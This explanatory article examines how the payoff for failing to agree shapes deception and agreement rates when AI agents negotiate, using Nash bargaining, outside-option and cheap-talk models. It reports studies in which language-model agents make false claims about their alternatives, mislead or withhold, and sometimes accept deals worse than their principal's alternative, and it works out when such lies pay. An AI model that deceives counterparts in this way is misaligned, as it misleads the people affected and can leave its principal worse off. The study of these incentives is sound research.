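# How the payoff for failing to agree affects deception and agreement rates when AI agents negotiate

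## What happens when negotiators fail to agree, and what counts as deception

A negotiation ends either in a deal that every party accepts or in no deal. A party's disagreement payoff, or no-deal payoff, is what it receives if there is no deal. For example, a seller who finds no buyer keeps the goods, and a candidate who turns down a job offer keeps her present job. These payoffs matter even in negotiations that succeed, because a party that loses little by walking away can hold out for better terms. Cooperative bargaining theory, the branch of game theory that studies how parties should share the gains from a deal, starts from these payoffs.

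The same issue now arises for AI agents, programs built on large language models that act on behalf of a person or organisation (the agent's principal). Researchers have had such agents haggle over groceries, job offers, licences for inventions and the division of work in a team. An agent has no goods or job of its own to fall back on, so its designers, its instructions and its principal's situation determine its no-deal payoff. That payoff may affect how honestly the agent bargains and how often it reaches a deal.

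### Dividing 100 points

Suppose two agents negotiate how to divide 100 points. If they fail to agree, agent 1 gets d1 points and agent 2 gets d2. The pair (d1, d2) is called the disagreement point. If another firm has offered agent 1 a deal worth 20 points and agent 2 has no alternative, then d1 is 20 and d2 is 0. The other firm's offer is an outside option, which is an alternative that a party can leave the negotiation to take. A party's best outside option is its BATNA, short for best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

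Agent 1 has no reason to accept less than 20 points, the amount it gets without a deal. This is its reservation value, the payoff at which it is indifferent between a deal and no deal. The surplus is the total value of a deal minus the two disagreement payoffs, here 100 − 20 − 0 = 80 points. The agreement zone is the set of deals that both agents prefer to no deal, here every division that gives agent 1 more than 20 points and agent 2 more than 0.

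In a sale, the reservation value is a price, and the disagreement payoff is often set to zero. A zero payoff does not mean that failure leaves the parties with nothing. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a bag of rice that the buyer could get elsewhere for $2.00 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $1.00. These are their reservation prices, and the $1.00 difference is the surplus. If the agents fail to agree, both score zero because the score counts only gains relative to the reservation price, but the buyer can still buy rice elsewhere for $2.00. Baumann (2022) notes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that setting the disagreement point to (0, 0) is a common convention.

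If the disagreement payoffs were 60 and 50, they would add up to more than the 100 points available, so the agreement zone would be empty and parting without a deal would be the right result. An impasse is a failure to agree when the agreement zone is not empty, and only an impasse wastes value. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a negotiation benchmark that uses business-school exercises, includes a test based on this distinction. The buyer of a site insists on complete freedom to use it, while the seller insists on preserving its current use, so no price can produce a deal. The researchers kept only models that walked away in all six trial runs.

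An agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal, therefore means little unless we know whether it includes cases with no agreement zone. Suppose that 20 of 100 negotiations have no agreement zone and rightly end without a deal, and that 72 of the other 80 end in a deal. The agreement rate is 72% over all cases and 90% over those where a deal could benefit both sides. Every scenario in Zhu and colleagues' main contests between models had an agreement zone, and agreement rates ranged from 78.9% to 96.5% depending on the model.

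### The Nash bargaining solution

With a disagreement point of (20, 0), the agreement zone leaves almost everything open: agent 1 might get 21 points or 99. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, laid down conditions that a reasonable choice should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Textbooks usually list four:

- Efficiency: no other available deal would be better for both parties.
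- Symmetry: parties in identical positions get identical gains.
- Scale invariance: the deal does not depend on the units in which either party's payoffs are measured, or on where its scale starts.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same.

The rule that satisfies these conditions, the Nash bargaining solution, selects the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If agent 1 gets x points, that product is

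(x − d1) × (100 − x − d2).

The two gains always add up to the surplus, 100 − d1 − d2, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Each agent therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

agent 1's share = d1 + (100 − d1 − d2)/2.

With disagreement payoffs of (0, 0), agent 1 gets 50 points. With (20, 0), it gets 20 + 80/2 = 60, and agent 2 gets 40. Each agent then gains 40 over its disagreement payoff, and the product of the gains is 1,600. An even split of the points would give gains of 30 and 50, with a product of 1,500. If agent 2 also had an alternative worth 20, each agent would again get 50. An agent's share rises by half a point for each point added to its own disagreement payoff and falls by half a point for each point added to the other agent's.

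The formula holds for a straight frontier, where one agent receives in full whatever the other gives up. In barter, where this is not so, the solution still maximises the product of the gains, but the gains need not be equal. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's values for these goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, a product of 56.

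Nash left out threats by assuming that neither side can affect the other's well-being without its consent. He also assumed that each side fully knows the other's preferences, so neither can gain by misstating its alternative. But an agent's disagreement payoff is often private, and the agent can then gain by seeming to have a good alternative, whether or not it has one. Suppose that d1 and d2 are both actually 0, but agent 2 believes that d1 is 20. If the two agents settle by applying the formula to that belief, agent 1 gets 60 points instead of 50.

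### Which behaviours count as deception

Suppose now that agent 1 has a rival offer worth only 5 points and would do better if agent 2 thought the offer was worth 20. The table lists four things agent 1 might do, with invented messages.

| Behaviour | Example | Misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | "Another firm has offered me 20 points." | Yes |
| Misleading true statement | "Another firm raised its offer this morning." (It went from 3 points to 5.) | Yes |
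| Silence | Agent 1 declines to discuss its other offers. | No |
| Tough offer | "I propose 60 for me and 40 for you." | No |

Misrepresentation is a statement meant to give a false belief about one's reservation value, outside option or preferences, even if the statement is literally true. For example, an agent that would accept 10 points misrepresents its reservation value if it says "I cannot go below 60." An agent that only demands 60 points is not misrepresenting anything, however greedy the demand, because it has made no claim about any of the three.

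Tough offers should be treated separately from deception because they can cause an impasse without any lie. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), each player chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down. A fall in the agreement rate is therefore not, by itself, evidence that agents have become less honest.

Silence is harder to classify as deception. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents that use software tools, treats withholding as concealment only when the agent knew the fact, the fact mattered, and the rest of the reply would leave the user with a false understanding. The same test works in bargaining. An agent that lists its offers without saying that the best one has expired has made a misleading statement, but refusing to list them at all would not be deceptive.

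Definitions of deception differ on whether it requires intent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. This matches ordinary usage, but intent is difficult to establish because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its output. For that reason, *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) leaves intent out of its labels. It counts a false claim as deception when the agent's own information contradicts the claim and the agent uses it to get the outcome it wants or to deflect a question. This test is more workable for AI agents, but it sometimes counts honest confusion as deception.

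Studies define deception differently, so their headline rates differ too. Taraz and colleagues put agents in a simulated company chat, where they assign work on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees privately refuse to work with a colleague, but one of them must do so, and another agent keeps asking for reasons. An agent can deceive, disclose the secret, withhold its reason, or give way. Among agents built on openly downloadable models, 135 pursued the refusal, and 107 of those (79%) either made false claims or passed off a true consideration as their real reason. This rate covers both false and misleading statements over a whole conversation.

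Zhu and colleagues used a narrower definition of deception and a different unit. Their judge, a language model, flagged only concrete false claims, such as a misstated BATNA or an invented instruction from a boss, and not vague talk of a tight budget. They counted lies per message and found about 11 per 100 messages for Grok 4 and about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told about 23 lies per 100 messages when negotiating several issues and about 50 when negotiating only a price, perhaps because price negotiations rely on claims that the other side cannot check.

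Whether agents count as deceptive can depend on the definition used. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that agents who knew both reservation prices seldom lied outright but regularly misled the other side or withheld helpful information. Those agents would look fairly honest if only false statements were counted. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) uses an even broader definition, under which a lie is any announced intention that differs from the agent's next action. It reports a 44% lie rate in a game about sustainability, even though the agents had no permission to lie. Under *AgentDecept*'s criteria, a changed plan would not count as deception without further evidence, and these announcements do not concern reservation values.

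Suppose an agent sends ten messages in one negotiation, of which one is false and two others are true but misleading. Its deception rate is 10% if only false messages count, 30% if misleading ones count too, and 100% if the measure is the share of negotiations that contain any deception. Comparing the headline rates of different studies is therefore mostly uninformative, but comparing two no-deal payoffs is informative when the definition, unit and task stay the same.

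### Where an AI agent's no-deal payoff comes from

For a human negotiator the no-deal payoff is a fact of life. For an AI agent it can take at least four forms.

The simplest way to set the payoff for failing to agree is to state it as a number in the prompt, the text that sets out the agent's task. Zhu and colleagues give each agent a private BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement) and credit it with that amount if the talks fail. Experimenters can easily change the number, but it has an effect only if the agent acts on it.

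A no-deal payoff can also be a reward in training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score. The score was the agent's gain from the deal, or zero if there was no deal. The gap between the reward for a deal and the reward for no deal matters because a designer who gave one point for any deal and nothing for failure would be training the agent to accept almost anything, regardless of the BATNA later given in its prompt.

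Instructions can imply a payoff for failing to agree without giving a number. "You must close the deal" implies that failure is very bad, but the agent has to infer how bad. The agents in the study by Taraz and colleagues had no explicit payoff. Their users told them to handle the assignment of work without waiting for approval, and the agents had to infer anything else about the consequences of failure from private messages and the pressure of the discussion.

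Finally, failing to agree has real consequences for the principal. The firm does not get the contract, or the employee has to work with the colleague after all. The principal faces these consequences even if nobody wrote them down for the agent.

These forms can conflict. In the 100-point example, agent 1's principal might really have an alternative worth 20 points, and the prompt might state this but also say "you must close the deal". If the agent gives more weight to the instruction, it may accept 10 points, leaving its principal 10 points worse off than with no deal. Something like this may already happen on a small scale. Most models that Zhu and colleagues tested never agreed to terms below a BATNA, but four did so in between 2% and 5% of cases, and the researchers suggest a bias towards closing deals as one explanation. Taraz and colleagues observed a conflict that ended the other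 way. The instruction was to get the work assigned, but the private messages showed what the user wanted to avoid, and most runs ended with the work unassigned because neither agent gave way.

Someone who writes d1 = 20 into a prompt therefore fixes only one of the four, and the agent may act on another. Anyone who sets or judges a no-deal payoff still needs to know whether it changes how often agents misrepresent their positions, whether it changes how often they agree when an agreement zone exists, and how to choose it. The choice matters even if both agents are perfectly honest, because raising d1 from 0 to 20 moves 10 points from agent 2 to agent 1 under the Nash solution.

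## Working out whether a lie about one's alternatives pays

An agent that overstates its alternative may get a larger share of the deal, but it may also lose the deal. The 100-point negotiation is simple enough to show when the gain outweighs the risk. Its figures are illustrations, not experimental results.

### How much the deal would move

Under the Nash bargaining solution, an agent with no alternative gets 55 points instead of 50 if it convinces the other agent that it has an alternative worth 10. Even a small exaggeration increases its payoff, as long as the claim still leaves a range of deals that both agents could accept.

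That changes if we ask when an agent would actually leave. Suppose agent 1 can expect 50 points by staying and has another offer worth 30. Agent 2 can ignore that offer, because agent 1 would lose 20 points by leaving. If the other offer is worth 60, agent 1 would leave unless agent 2 matched it. An outside option therefore matters only if it is worth more than the agent would get from bargaining anyway. Economists call this the outside option principle and credit it to Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*.

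The table shows agent 1's share under each rule if agent 2 believes the claim, has no alternative of its own and is equally patient.

| Option that agent 1 claims | Share if the option counts as the disagreement payoff | Share under the outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |

The principle comes from a model in which two parties take turns making offers and a deal loses value with each round of delay (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989, *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*). If the deal loses 10% of its value each round, the agent that proposes first gets 52.6 of the 100 points and the other gets 47.4. The second agent accepts because, if it waited a round and demanded 52.6 points for itself, they would be worth only 47.4 now. If the loss is 1% a round, the split is 50.25 to 49.75, so equally patient agents that exchange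 offers quickly end up with close to 50 each.

If agent 1 has an outside option of 60, agent 2 must offer it 60 when its own turn to propose comes, and can keep 40. Points lose 10% of their value with each round of delay, so those 40 points are worth 36 in the round before. Agent 1 can therefore open by offering 36 and keep 64. As the delay between offers shrinks, agent 1's share falls towards 60.

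The two rules differ because they rest on different assumptions about how talks fail. A party may walk out, an outside event may end the talks, or the talks may go on forever. A party walks out only if that beats staying, so its exit option sets a minimum for its share and otherwise has no effect. An outside event, such as a sudden budget freeze, forces both parties to take their alternatives. Even an alternative worth 30 then makes refusing an offer less risky, which improves the terms a party can get. In that case, the Nash formula should use the payoffs after a breakdown as the disagreement point. If delay is the only pressure to agree, it should instead use what the parties would get from endless talks, which is usually nothing.

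Often both pressures are present. Binmore and colleagues show in their 1989 survey that the disagreement payoff is then

λb/(λ + ρ),

where b is what the party gets after a breakdown, λ is the rate at which outside events end the talks, and ρ is the rate at which the party discounts the future. If λ and ρ are equal for both agents, only half of the breakdown payoff counts. Overstating that payoff by 10 then gains 2.5 points instead of 5.

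For AI agents, which rule applies therefore depends on the set-up. If the software may cut off the talks at an unpredictable moment and then credit each agent with its alternative, slightly exaggerating that alternative can get an agent a better deal. If only the agents can end the talks, and they lose by delaying, an agent gains nothing by claiming an option worth less than the deal it would get anyway. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) say that many economists ignored this difference. Their experiment, reported in *An outside option experiment*, favoured the outside option principle.

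The principle depends on when an agent can leave. In the standard model, an agent can leave only after it has heard and refused an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Shaked studied a variant in which an agent can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in a fast telephone market. In this variant, the theory allows "This is my final offer" to be either a credible threat or an empty one.

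### Setting the gain against the risk of impasse

A lie can cause an impasse even if the other side believes it. Agent 2 may conclude that no deal is possible and leave. Agent 1 may also have to refuse an offer it would like to accept, because accepting would expose the lie.

Let p be the probability of an impasse that the lie adds. Suppose both agents have the same no-deal payoff d, honest agents always agree on 50 points each, and overstating by 10 gives agent 1 a share of 55 if there is still a deal. Lying pays if

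(1 − p) × 55 + p × d > 50,

which is the same as

p < 5/(55 − d).

| No-deal payoff of each agent (d) | What agent 1 loses if the lie causes an impasse (55 − d) | Lying pays if the added risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15 | 33% |
| 0 | 55 | 9% |
| −50 | 105 | 5% |

A no-deal payoff of −50 means that failing to agree leaves the agent worse off than if it had never negotiated, for instance because of a penalty. The lie gains 5 points in every row, but an impasse loses the agent seven times as many points at −50 as at 40. Other things equal, a worse no-deal payoff therefore deters lying. Similarly, in Rasmusen's model, the party with more to lose from a breakdown has less reason to make tough offers.

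The thresholds are slightly too high if honest negotiations sometimes fail too. If 20% of honest negotiations fail, the lie can raise agent 1's share only in the other 80%, and the threshold at d = 0 falls from 9.1% to 7.3%.

Under the outside option principle, the size of the lie matters more. An agent with no alternative gains nothing by claiming an option of 30, so that lie isn't worth any added risk. Claiming an option of 60 gains it 10 points, so that lie is worthwhile if the added risk is below 10/60, or about 17%. We should expect few small exaggerations, though large ones may still be tempting.

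### Changing one agent's payoff, or both

The condition "other things equal" is hard to meet, because changing a no-deal payoff also changes the risk of impasse and the size of the lie an agent might want to tell. Both effects depend on whose payoff changes.

For a lie of a given size, the threshold depends only on the surplus, so it doesn't matter which agent's no-deal payoff changes. Under the Nash solution, each agent gains half the surplus. Overstating one's no-deal payoff by 10 adds 5 points to that gain if the lie works, and puts half the surplus plus 5 points at risk. The threshold is therefore 10/(surplus + 10). Lowering either agent's no-deal payoff from 0 to −50 raises the surplus from 100 to 150 and cuts the threshold from 9.1% to 6.25%.

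The risk of impasse, however, depends heavily on whose payoff falls. Suppose agent 1 demands 60 points and agent 2 offers it 45. A rule Zeuthen proposed in 1930 predicts which of them gives way. For each proposal, multiply the two agents' gains over the disagreement point. The agent whose proposal has the smaller product gives way, as Binmore and colleagues explain in the same survey.

| No-deal payoffs (agent 1, agent 2) | Product if agent 1 gets 60 | Product if agent 1 gets 45 | Who gives way |
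|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | 45 × 55 = 2,475 | Agent 1 |
| (0, −50) | 60 × 90 = 5,400 | 45 × 105 = 4,725 | Agent 2 |
| (−50, 0) | 110 × 40 = 4,400 | 95 × 55 = 5,225 | Agent 1 |
| (−50, −50) | 110 × 90 = 9,900 | 95 × 105 = 9,975 | Agent 1 |

Lowering only agent 2's payoff makes agent 2 give way, so agent 1 can bluff with less risk of an impasse. This reduction in risk may outweigh the drop in the threshold. Suppose the added risk from a lie is 10% when both payoffs are 0. Lying does not pay, because the threshold is 9.1%. If agent 2's payoff then falls to −50, the threshold falls to 6.25%. Lying now pays if the added risk falls to 5%, but honesty is still better if it falls only to 8%.

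Lowering only agent 1's payoff for failing to agree gives it more to hide. Suppose that payoff is −50, agent 2's is 0, and agent 2 asks about it directly. If agent 1 answers honestly, it gets only 25 points under the Nash formula. If it claims an ordinary payoff of 0 and agent 2 believes it, it gets 50. The lie gains 25 points and puts 100 at risk, so it is worthwhile as long as it adds less than 25% to the risk of impasse. For a 10-point exaggeration the limit was 6.25%. A desperate agent therefore has less reason to tell a small lie but may have good reason to tell a big one. It can also reduce the risk of impasse by abandoning a bluff that is about to fail and accepting the offer on the table.

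If both payoffs fall, all these effects occur together. A larger surplus also makes a lie of a given size less likely to hide the agreement zone. When both payoffs are 40, the surplus is 20 points. If agent 1 overstates its payoff by 10, agent 2 sees a surplus of only 10, and if agent 1 overstates it by 20, a deal looks pointless to agent 2. When both payoffs are −50, overstating by 10 reduces the apparent surplus only from 200 points to 190.

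Theory therefore does not determine whether worse no-deal payoffs make lying more or less attractive overall. Suppose the added risk were 40% when both payoffs are 40, 8% when they are 0, and 6% when they are −50. The corresponding thresholds are 33%, 9% and 5%, so lying would be worthwhile only when the payoffs are 0. Predictions for real agents require observing them to estimate how fast the risk changes as the payoffs get worse.

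Even a real outside option can hurt its owner. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller whose buyers may delay their replies to signal that they place a low value on the good. If the seller can stop bargaining and sell elsewhere, delay becomes a less useful signal for low-value buyers. High-value buyers then no longer always accept the seller's offer at once, and the seller ends up worse off.

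### Whether the other side should believe the claim

The calculations so far assume that agent 2 believes what agent 1 says. But agent 1 can claim to have another offer when it has none, and agent 2 often cannot check. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning talk that does not directly affect anyone's payoff.

Cheap talk can carry information when the speaker benefits from being understood correctly. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a firm with one job for high-ability workers and another for low-ability workers. A worker who would be unhappy in the wrong job has no reason to lie about her ability. But if she wants the high-ability job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays more, the firm learns nothing when she says that her ability is high. An agent with a poor alternative has a similar reason to lie, since it wants the other side to think that its alternative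 is good.

If a claim raised an agent's share without any risk, every agent would make it and listeners would learn to ignore it. van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, prove a general version of this point. In their model, both parties know that some deal is better for both than no deal, but neither knows the other's no-deal payoff. Suppose the parties divide a fixed total and every combination of private payoffs is possible. If a procedure always ends in a deal, a party's expected share cannot depend on that party's no-deal payoff. A higher no-deal payoff can therefore raise the expected share only if the talks sometimes fail.

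In *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) prove a related result for a seller who listens to a buyer and then posts a final price. With one good and a single sale, talk cannot improve either side's expected payoff. In one of their examples, the buyer values the good at $100, $50 or $10, and the seller, whose cost is either $40 or $0, does best to charge $50. Both sides would gain if buyers who value the good at $50 said so and the seller adjusted its prices for the rest, sometimes to $10. But a buyer who values the good at $50 gains nothing by saying so and expects to gain $24 by pretending otherwise. The seller can foresee this, so it ignores the buyer's message.

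Claiming a good alternative is more believable when the claim puts the deal at risk, because an agent with a poor alternative has more to lose. Suppose agent 1 has an alternative worth either 40 points or nothing, and agent 2 has none. Under the Nash formula, agent 1 gets 70 of the 100 points if it claims the good alternative, instead of 50. But the claim leaves agent 2 with only 30, and agent 2 sometimes decides that the talks are no longer worth its time. If agent 1 has no alternative, it should make the claim only when the risk of this is below 29%. If it really has the alternative, it should make the claim at any risk below 67%. When the risk is between 29% and 67%, agent 2 can therefore believe the claim, because only an agent that has the alternative would make it.

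Economists have studied this question since at least *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989). In *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) used data from millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show that they would cut the price for a quick sale. A seller who can wait has little reason to copy them, so buyers can take the signal seriously. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) applies similar reasoning to disputes between states. A state less willing to fight may avoid making a large demand because it could end up with less from the negotiation, so a large demand can be informative even though making one has no direct effect on the state's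 payoff.

Talk can also help when the parties negotiate over more than price. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser describe a dealer with one car, either red or blue, and a buyer who does not know which. Some buyers want only their favourite colour, while others would pay almost as much for either. If buyers state their favourite before they learn the colour, the dealer charges less when the car matches it. The dealer's expected profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's expected gain rises from $0.50 to $2. No buyer gains by naming the wrong colour, although buyers would still like the dealer to underestimate what they would pay.

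When the deal itself gives agents no reason to be honest, a listener can still take into account how often such claims are true. Suppose 20% of agents have an alternative worth 20 points, and half of the others falsely claim one. Only a third of the claims are then true, so a claimed alternative is worth 6.7 points on average. If agent 2 applies the Nash formula to that average, the claim raises agent 1's share by 3.3 points instead of 10. An agent with no alternative then gains from lying only if the added risk of losing the deal is below about 6%, instead of 17%. Agents that truthfully claim an alternative also get the smaller increase.

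Evidence can restore some of the lost value. A car buyer's threat to go to a competitor sounds like a bluff, as Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note, but it is more believable if he shows the competitor's business card or a purchase proposal. Knowing the market also helps a listener reject impossible claims. In *Credible Nash Bargaining Solution for Bilateral Trading Networks* (2026), an outside option counts as credible only if the party could get that payoff in a stable outcome of the market without the current deal. For example, a seller's claim to have a $500 offer is not credible if no other buyer would pay more than $300.

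A party can also show strength by waiting. In Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, parties that expect large gains from a deal are more impatient and concede earlier. A long delay therefore suggests that a party has less to gain from the deal, and it is harder to fake than a statement because the party loses something by waiting. This signal may be weak between AI agents if neither they nor their principals lose anything by waiting.

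With AI agents, researchers can check separately whether claims carry information and whether listeners respond to them. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, call the first positive signalling and the second positive listening. Without positive listening, an agent makes the same offers whatever the other side claims, so lying to it about an alternative gains nothing and may still cause an impasse.

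### When the parties will meet again

Repeated dealings can make honesty worthwhile even when price is the only issue. In another example from Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, a seller with no costs repeatedly offers a good to a buyer who values it at either $4 or $9, with equal probability each time. A dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now. If the two can't communicate, the seller charges $9 every time and the buyer never gains anything.

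The buyer and seller both do better if they follow a four-round cycle. In the first round, the buyer states his value and the seller charges that amount. For the next three rounds, the seller charges the other price, so a buyer who admits to a value of $9 then pays $4. If he claims a value of $4 instead, he saves $5 immediately but gives up later gains worth about $6.10, so he earns more by being honest. The seller doesn't need to detect the lie, because the buyer's claim sets the later prices. The arrangement depends on patience. If a dollar in the next round were worth only 80 cents, the later gains would be worth about $4.88 and the buyer would earn more by lying.

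In most business relationships, the penalty for lying depends on discovery. A supplier who blames rising costs too often may lose customers who learn that the claim is exaggerated. In the 100-point example, the net gain from lying is 5 points minus the expected loss in later deals. Suppose both no-deal payoffs are 0, agent 2 has a 20% chance of discovering the lie, and agent 1 would then lose 10 points in later deals. The expected loss is 2 points, which lowers the threshold from 9.1% to 3/55, or 5.5%. If agent 1 would lose 25 points, the expected loss equals the 5-point gain, so lying does not benefit agent 1 even when it adds no risk of impasse.

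This deterrent works only if the other side can recognise the agent or its principal next time and the agent takes later deals into account. An AI agent that handles a single negotiation, and whose instructions mention only that negotiation, may ignore the loss of trust that its principal will suffer.

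## Working out how the no-deal payoff changes the agreement rate

Negotiators can fail to agree without telling any lies. If neither side knows the other's reservation value, each has a reason to hold out for a better price, and sometimes both hold out for too much. A worse no-deal payoff gives them more to lose by holding out, so more negotiations should end in a deal. A simple game lets us calculate how many more, and what the downside is.

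### Why hidden reservation values cause impasses

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) introduces a game in which a buyer and a seller each submit one sealed price. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they do not trade, and neither gains anything. In the standard example, the good is worth v to the buyer and s to the seller, where v and s are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1. Each side knows only its own value.

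Suppose the seller's asks are spread evenly from 25 cents upwards. A buyer who raises her bid by a cent wins a few more deals, each worth v minus the bid, but pays half a cent more in every deal she would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

v − bid = (bid − 1/4)/2, or bid = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The same reasoning for a seller who faces bids of up to 75 cents gives

ask = 2s/3 + 1/4.

The two rules are consistent with each other because they make the lowest ask 25 cents and the highest bid 75 cents. Neither side can do better by changing its rule alone, so the rules form an equilibrium.

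The bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds s by at least 1/4. A buyer who values the good at 60 cents bids 48, and a seller who values it at 40 cents asks 52. They do not trade, although any price between 40 and 60 cents would have left both better off.

The buyer values the good more than the seller in half of all pairs, but by at least 1/4 in only (3/4)²/2, or 28.1%, of all pairs. The agreement rate is therefore 28.1% over all pairs and 56.3% over pairs with an agreement zone. As Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) point out in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, the parties still obtain 84% of the possible gains because the lost deals are the least valuable ones.

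### Adding a penalty for failure

Now suppose each side must pay a penalty c if they do not trade. The results below are illustrations that assume both sides have to take part, know the penalty and play the same kind of equilibrium as before. The game has other equilibria. For example, without a penalty, there is one in which every buyer bids $0, every seller asks $1 and nobody trades.

The penalty raises the buyer's reservation value from v to v + c, because she would now pay up to c more than the good is worth to her to avoid it. It lowers the seller's from s to s − c. The rules for the best offers become

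bid = 2(v + c)/3 + (lowest ask)/3

ask = 2(s − c)/3 + (highest bid)/3.

The lowest ask comes from a seller with s = 0 and the highest bid from a buyer with v = 1. Solving for these gives a lowest ask of 1/4 − c/2 and a highest bid of 3/4 + c/2, so

bid = 2v/3 + 1/12 + c/2

ask = 2s/3 + 1/4 − c/2.

Trade now needs a gap between v and s of only 1/4 − 3c/2. This formula holds for penalties from 0 to 1/6.

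| Penalty on each side | Smallest gap that leads to trade | Agreement rate, all pairs | Agreement rate, pairs where v exceeds s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 28.1% | 56.3% |
| 1/12 | 1/8 | 38.3% | 76.6% |
| 1/6 | 0 | 50% | 100% |

With a penalty of 1/12, the buyer who values the good at 60 cents bids 52.5 cents, the seller who values it at 40 cents asks 47.5, and they trade at 50. If each side instead received 1/12 when the talks failed, a pair would trade only when the buyer's value exceeded the seller's by at least 3/8, and the agreement rate over all pairs would fall to 19.5%.

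Splitting the penalty differently changes the price but not the agreement rate. If the buyer pays the whole penalty of 1/6, the smallest gap is still 1/8 and 38.3% of pairs still agree. But the price in each deal is 1/12 higher than if both sides paid 1/12, so penalising only one agent also moves money to the other.

The last column of the table leaves out pairs in which the seller values the good more than the buyer does. But a penalty gives some of those pairs an agreement zone too, because they would rather make a bad deal than take the penalty. With a penalty of 1/6 on each side, 77.8% of pairs have a deal that both prefer to failing, and only 64% of those pairs agree. Comparisons of agreement rates at different penalties should use the same set of pairs, preferably those that have an agreement zone without any penalty.

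### Why more agreement does not mean more openness

The buyer's reservation value rises by the full penalty, c, but her bid rises by only c/2. Her higher reservation value alone would raise the bid by 2c/3. But the seller is also more anxious to agree and asks for less, so the buyer can bid c/6 less.

With no penalty, a buyer who values the good at 75 cents bids 58 cents, 17 cents below the most she would pay. With a penalty of 1/6 of a dollar, she would pay up to 92 cents but bids only 67, which is 25 cents below her limit. Agreement becomes more frequent even though each side's offer is further from its limit.

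This is hard bargaining rather than misrepresentation, because a bid is not a statement. But if agents could talk, and a buyer said "I can't go any higher" to support her bid, her words would be further from the truth when there is a penalty. Agents might therefore understate their limits by more while agreeing more often. It is less clear whether they would understate them more frequently, because a worse no-deal payoff also means that a lie of a given size is worthwhile only if the risk of impasse is lower. The game has no conversation, and Ausubel and colleagues note that talk before the offers could upset its equilibrium.

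### What the extra agreements cost

If nobody receives the penalties, they are a pure loss. The next table gives averages over all pairs, for both sides together.

| Penalty on each side | Gains from trade | Penalties paid | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.141 | 0 | 0.141 |
| 1/12 | 0.160 | 0.103 | 0.057 |
| 1/6 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0 |

For example, with a penalty of 1/6 for each party, half of all pairs fail to agree and each of those pairs loses 1/3 in total, so the average loss across all pairs is 1/6. The average gain from trade is also 1/6, so although the agreement rate rises from 28.1% to 50%, the parties are on average no better off than if they had not negotiated.

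The benefit is small because the additional deals are worth little. The average deal is worth 0.50 without a penalty and 0.33 with a penalty of 1/6. Even when the penalty is tiny, negotiators lose about five times as much to it as they gain from the additional trades. At a penalty of 1/6, every pair that could gain from trading does, so the penalty falls only on pairs that were right not to trade.

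A higher agreement rate is therefore not a measure of success. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark for negotiating AI agents, uses more informative measures. It scores agents separately on cases with and without an agreement zone, and it splits an agent's share of the available surplus into how often it agrees and how much it gets when it does. These measures would show the additional agreements in the example, but the penalties would still have to be subtracted.

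### When someone else receives the penalty

If the penalties go to a third party instead of being lost, the two negotiators still end up with a combined 0.057 or 0, but the total including the third party's income rises from 0.141 to 0.160 or 0.167. Whether that is an improvement depends on who receives the money and what they do with it.

Suppose a trading platform puts the penalties into a fund and shares it equally among all participants, whether or not they reached a deal. With a penalty of 1/6, each participant would get back an average of 1/12 per negotiation. If there are many participants, no one can noticeably change their own refund, so the refund doesn't alter the incentives the penalty creates. Including the refund, each side would gain 0.083 on average, compared with 0.070 without a penalty. Firms that expect to negotiate often, sometimes with a lot to gain and sometimes with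 little, might all want to join.

A platform that keeps the money has different interests. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) work out how a broker would maximize profit if the buyer and seller could trade only through it. In the uniform example, the broker earns most by allowing trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/2, which is true of 12.5% of pairs.

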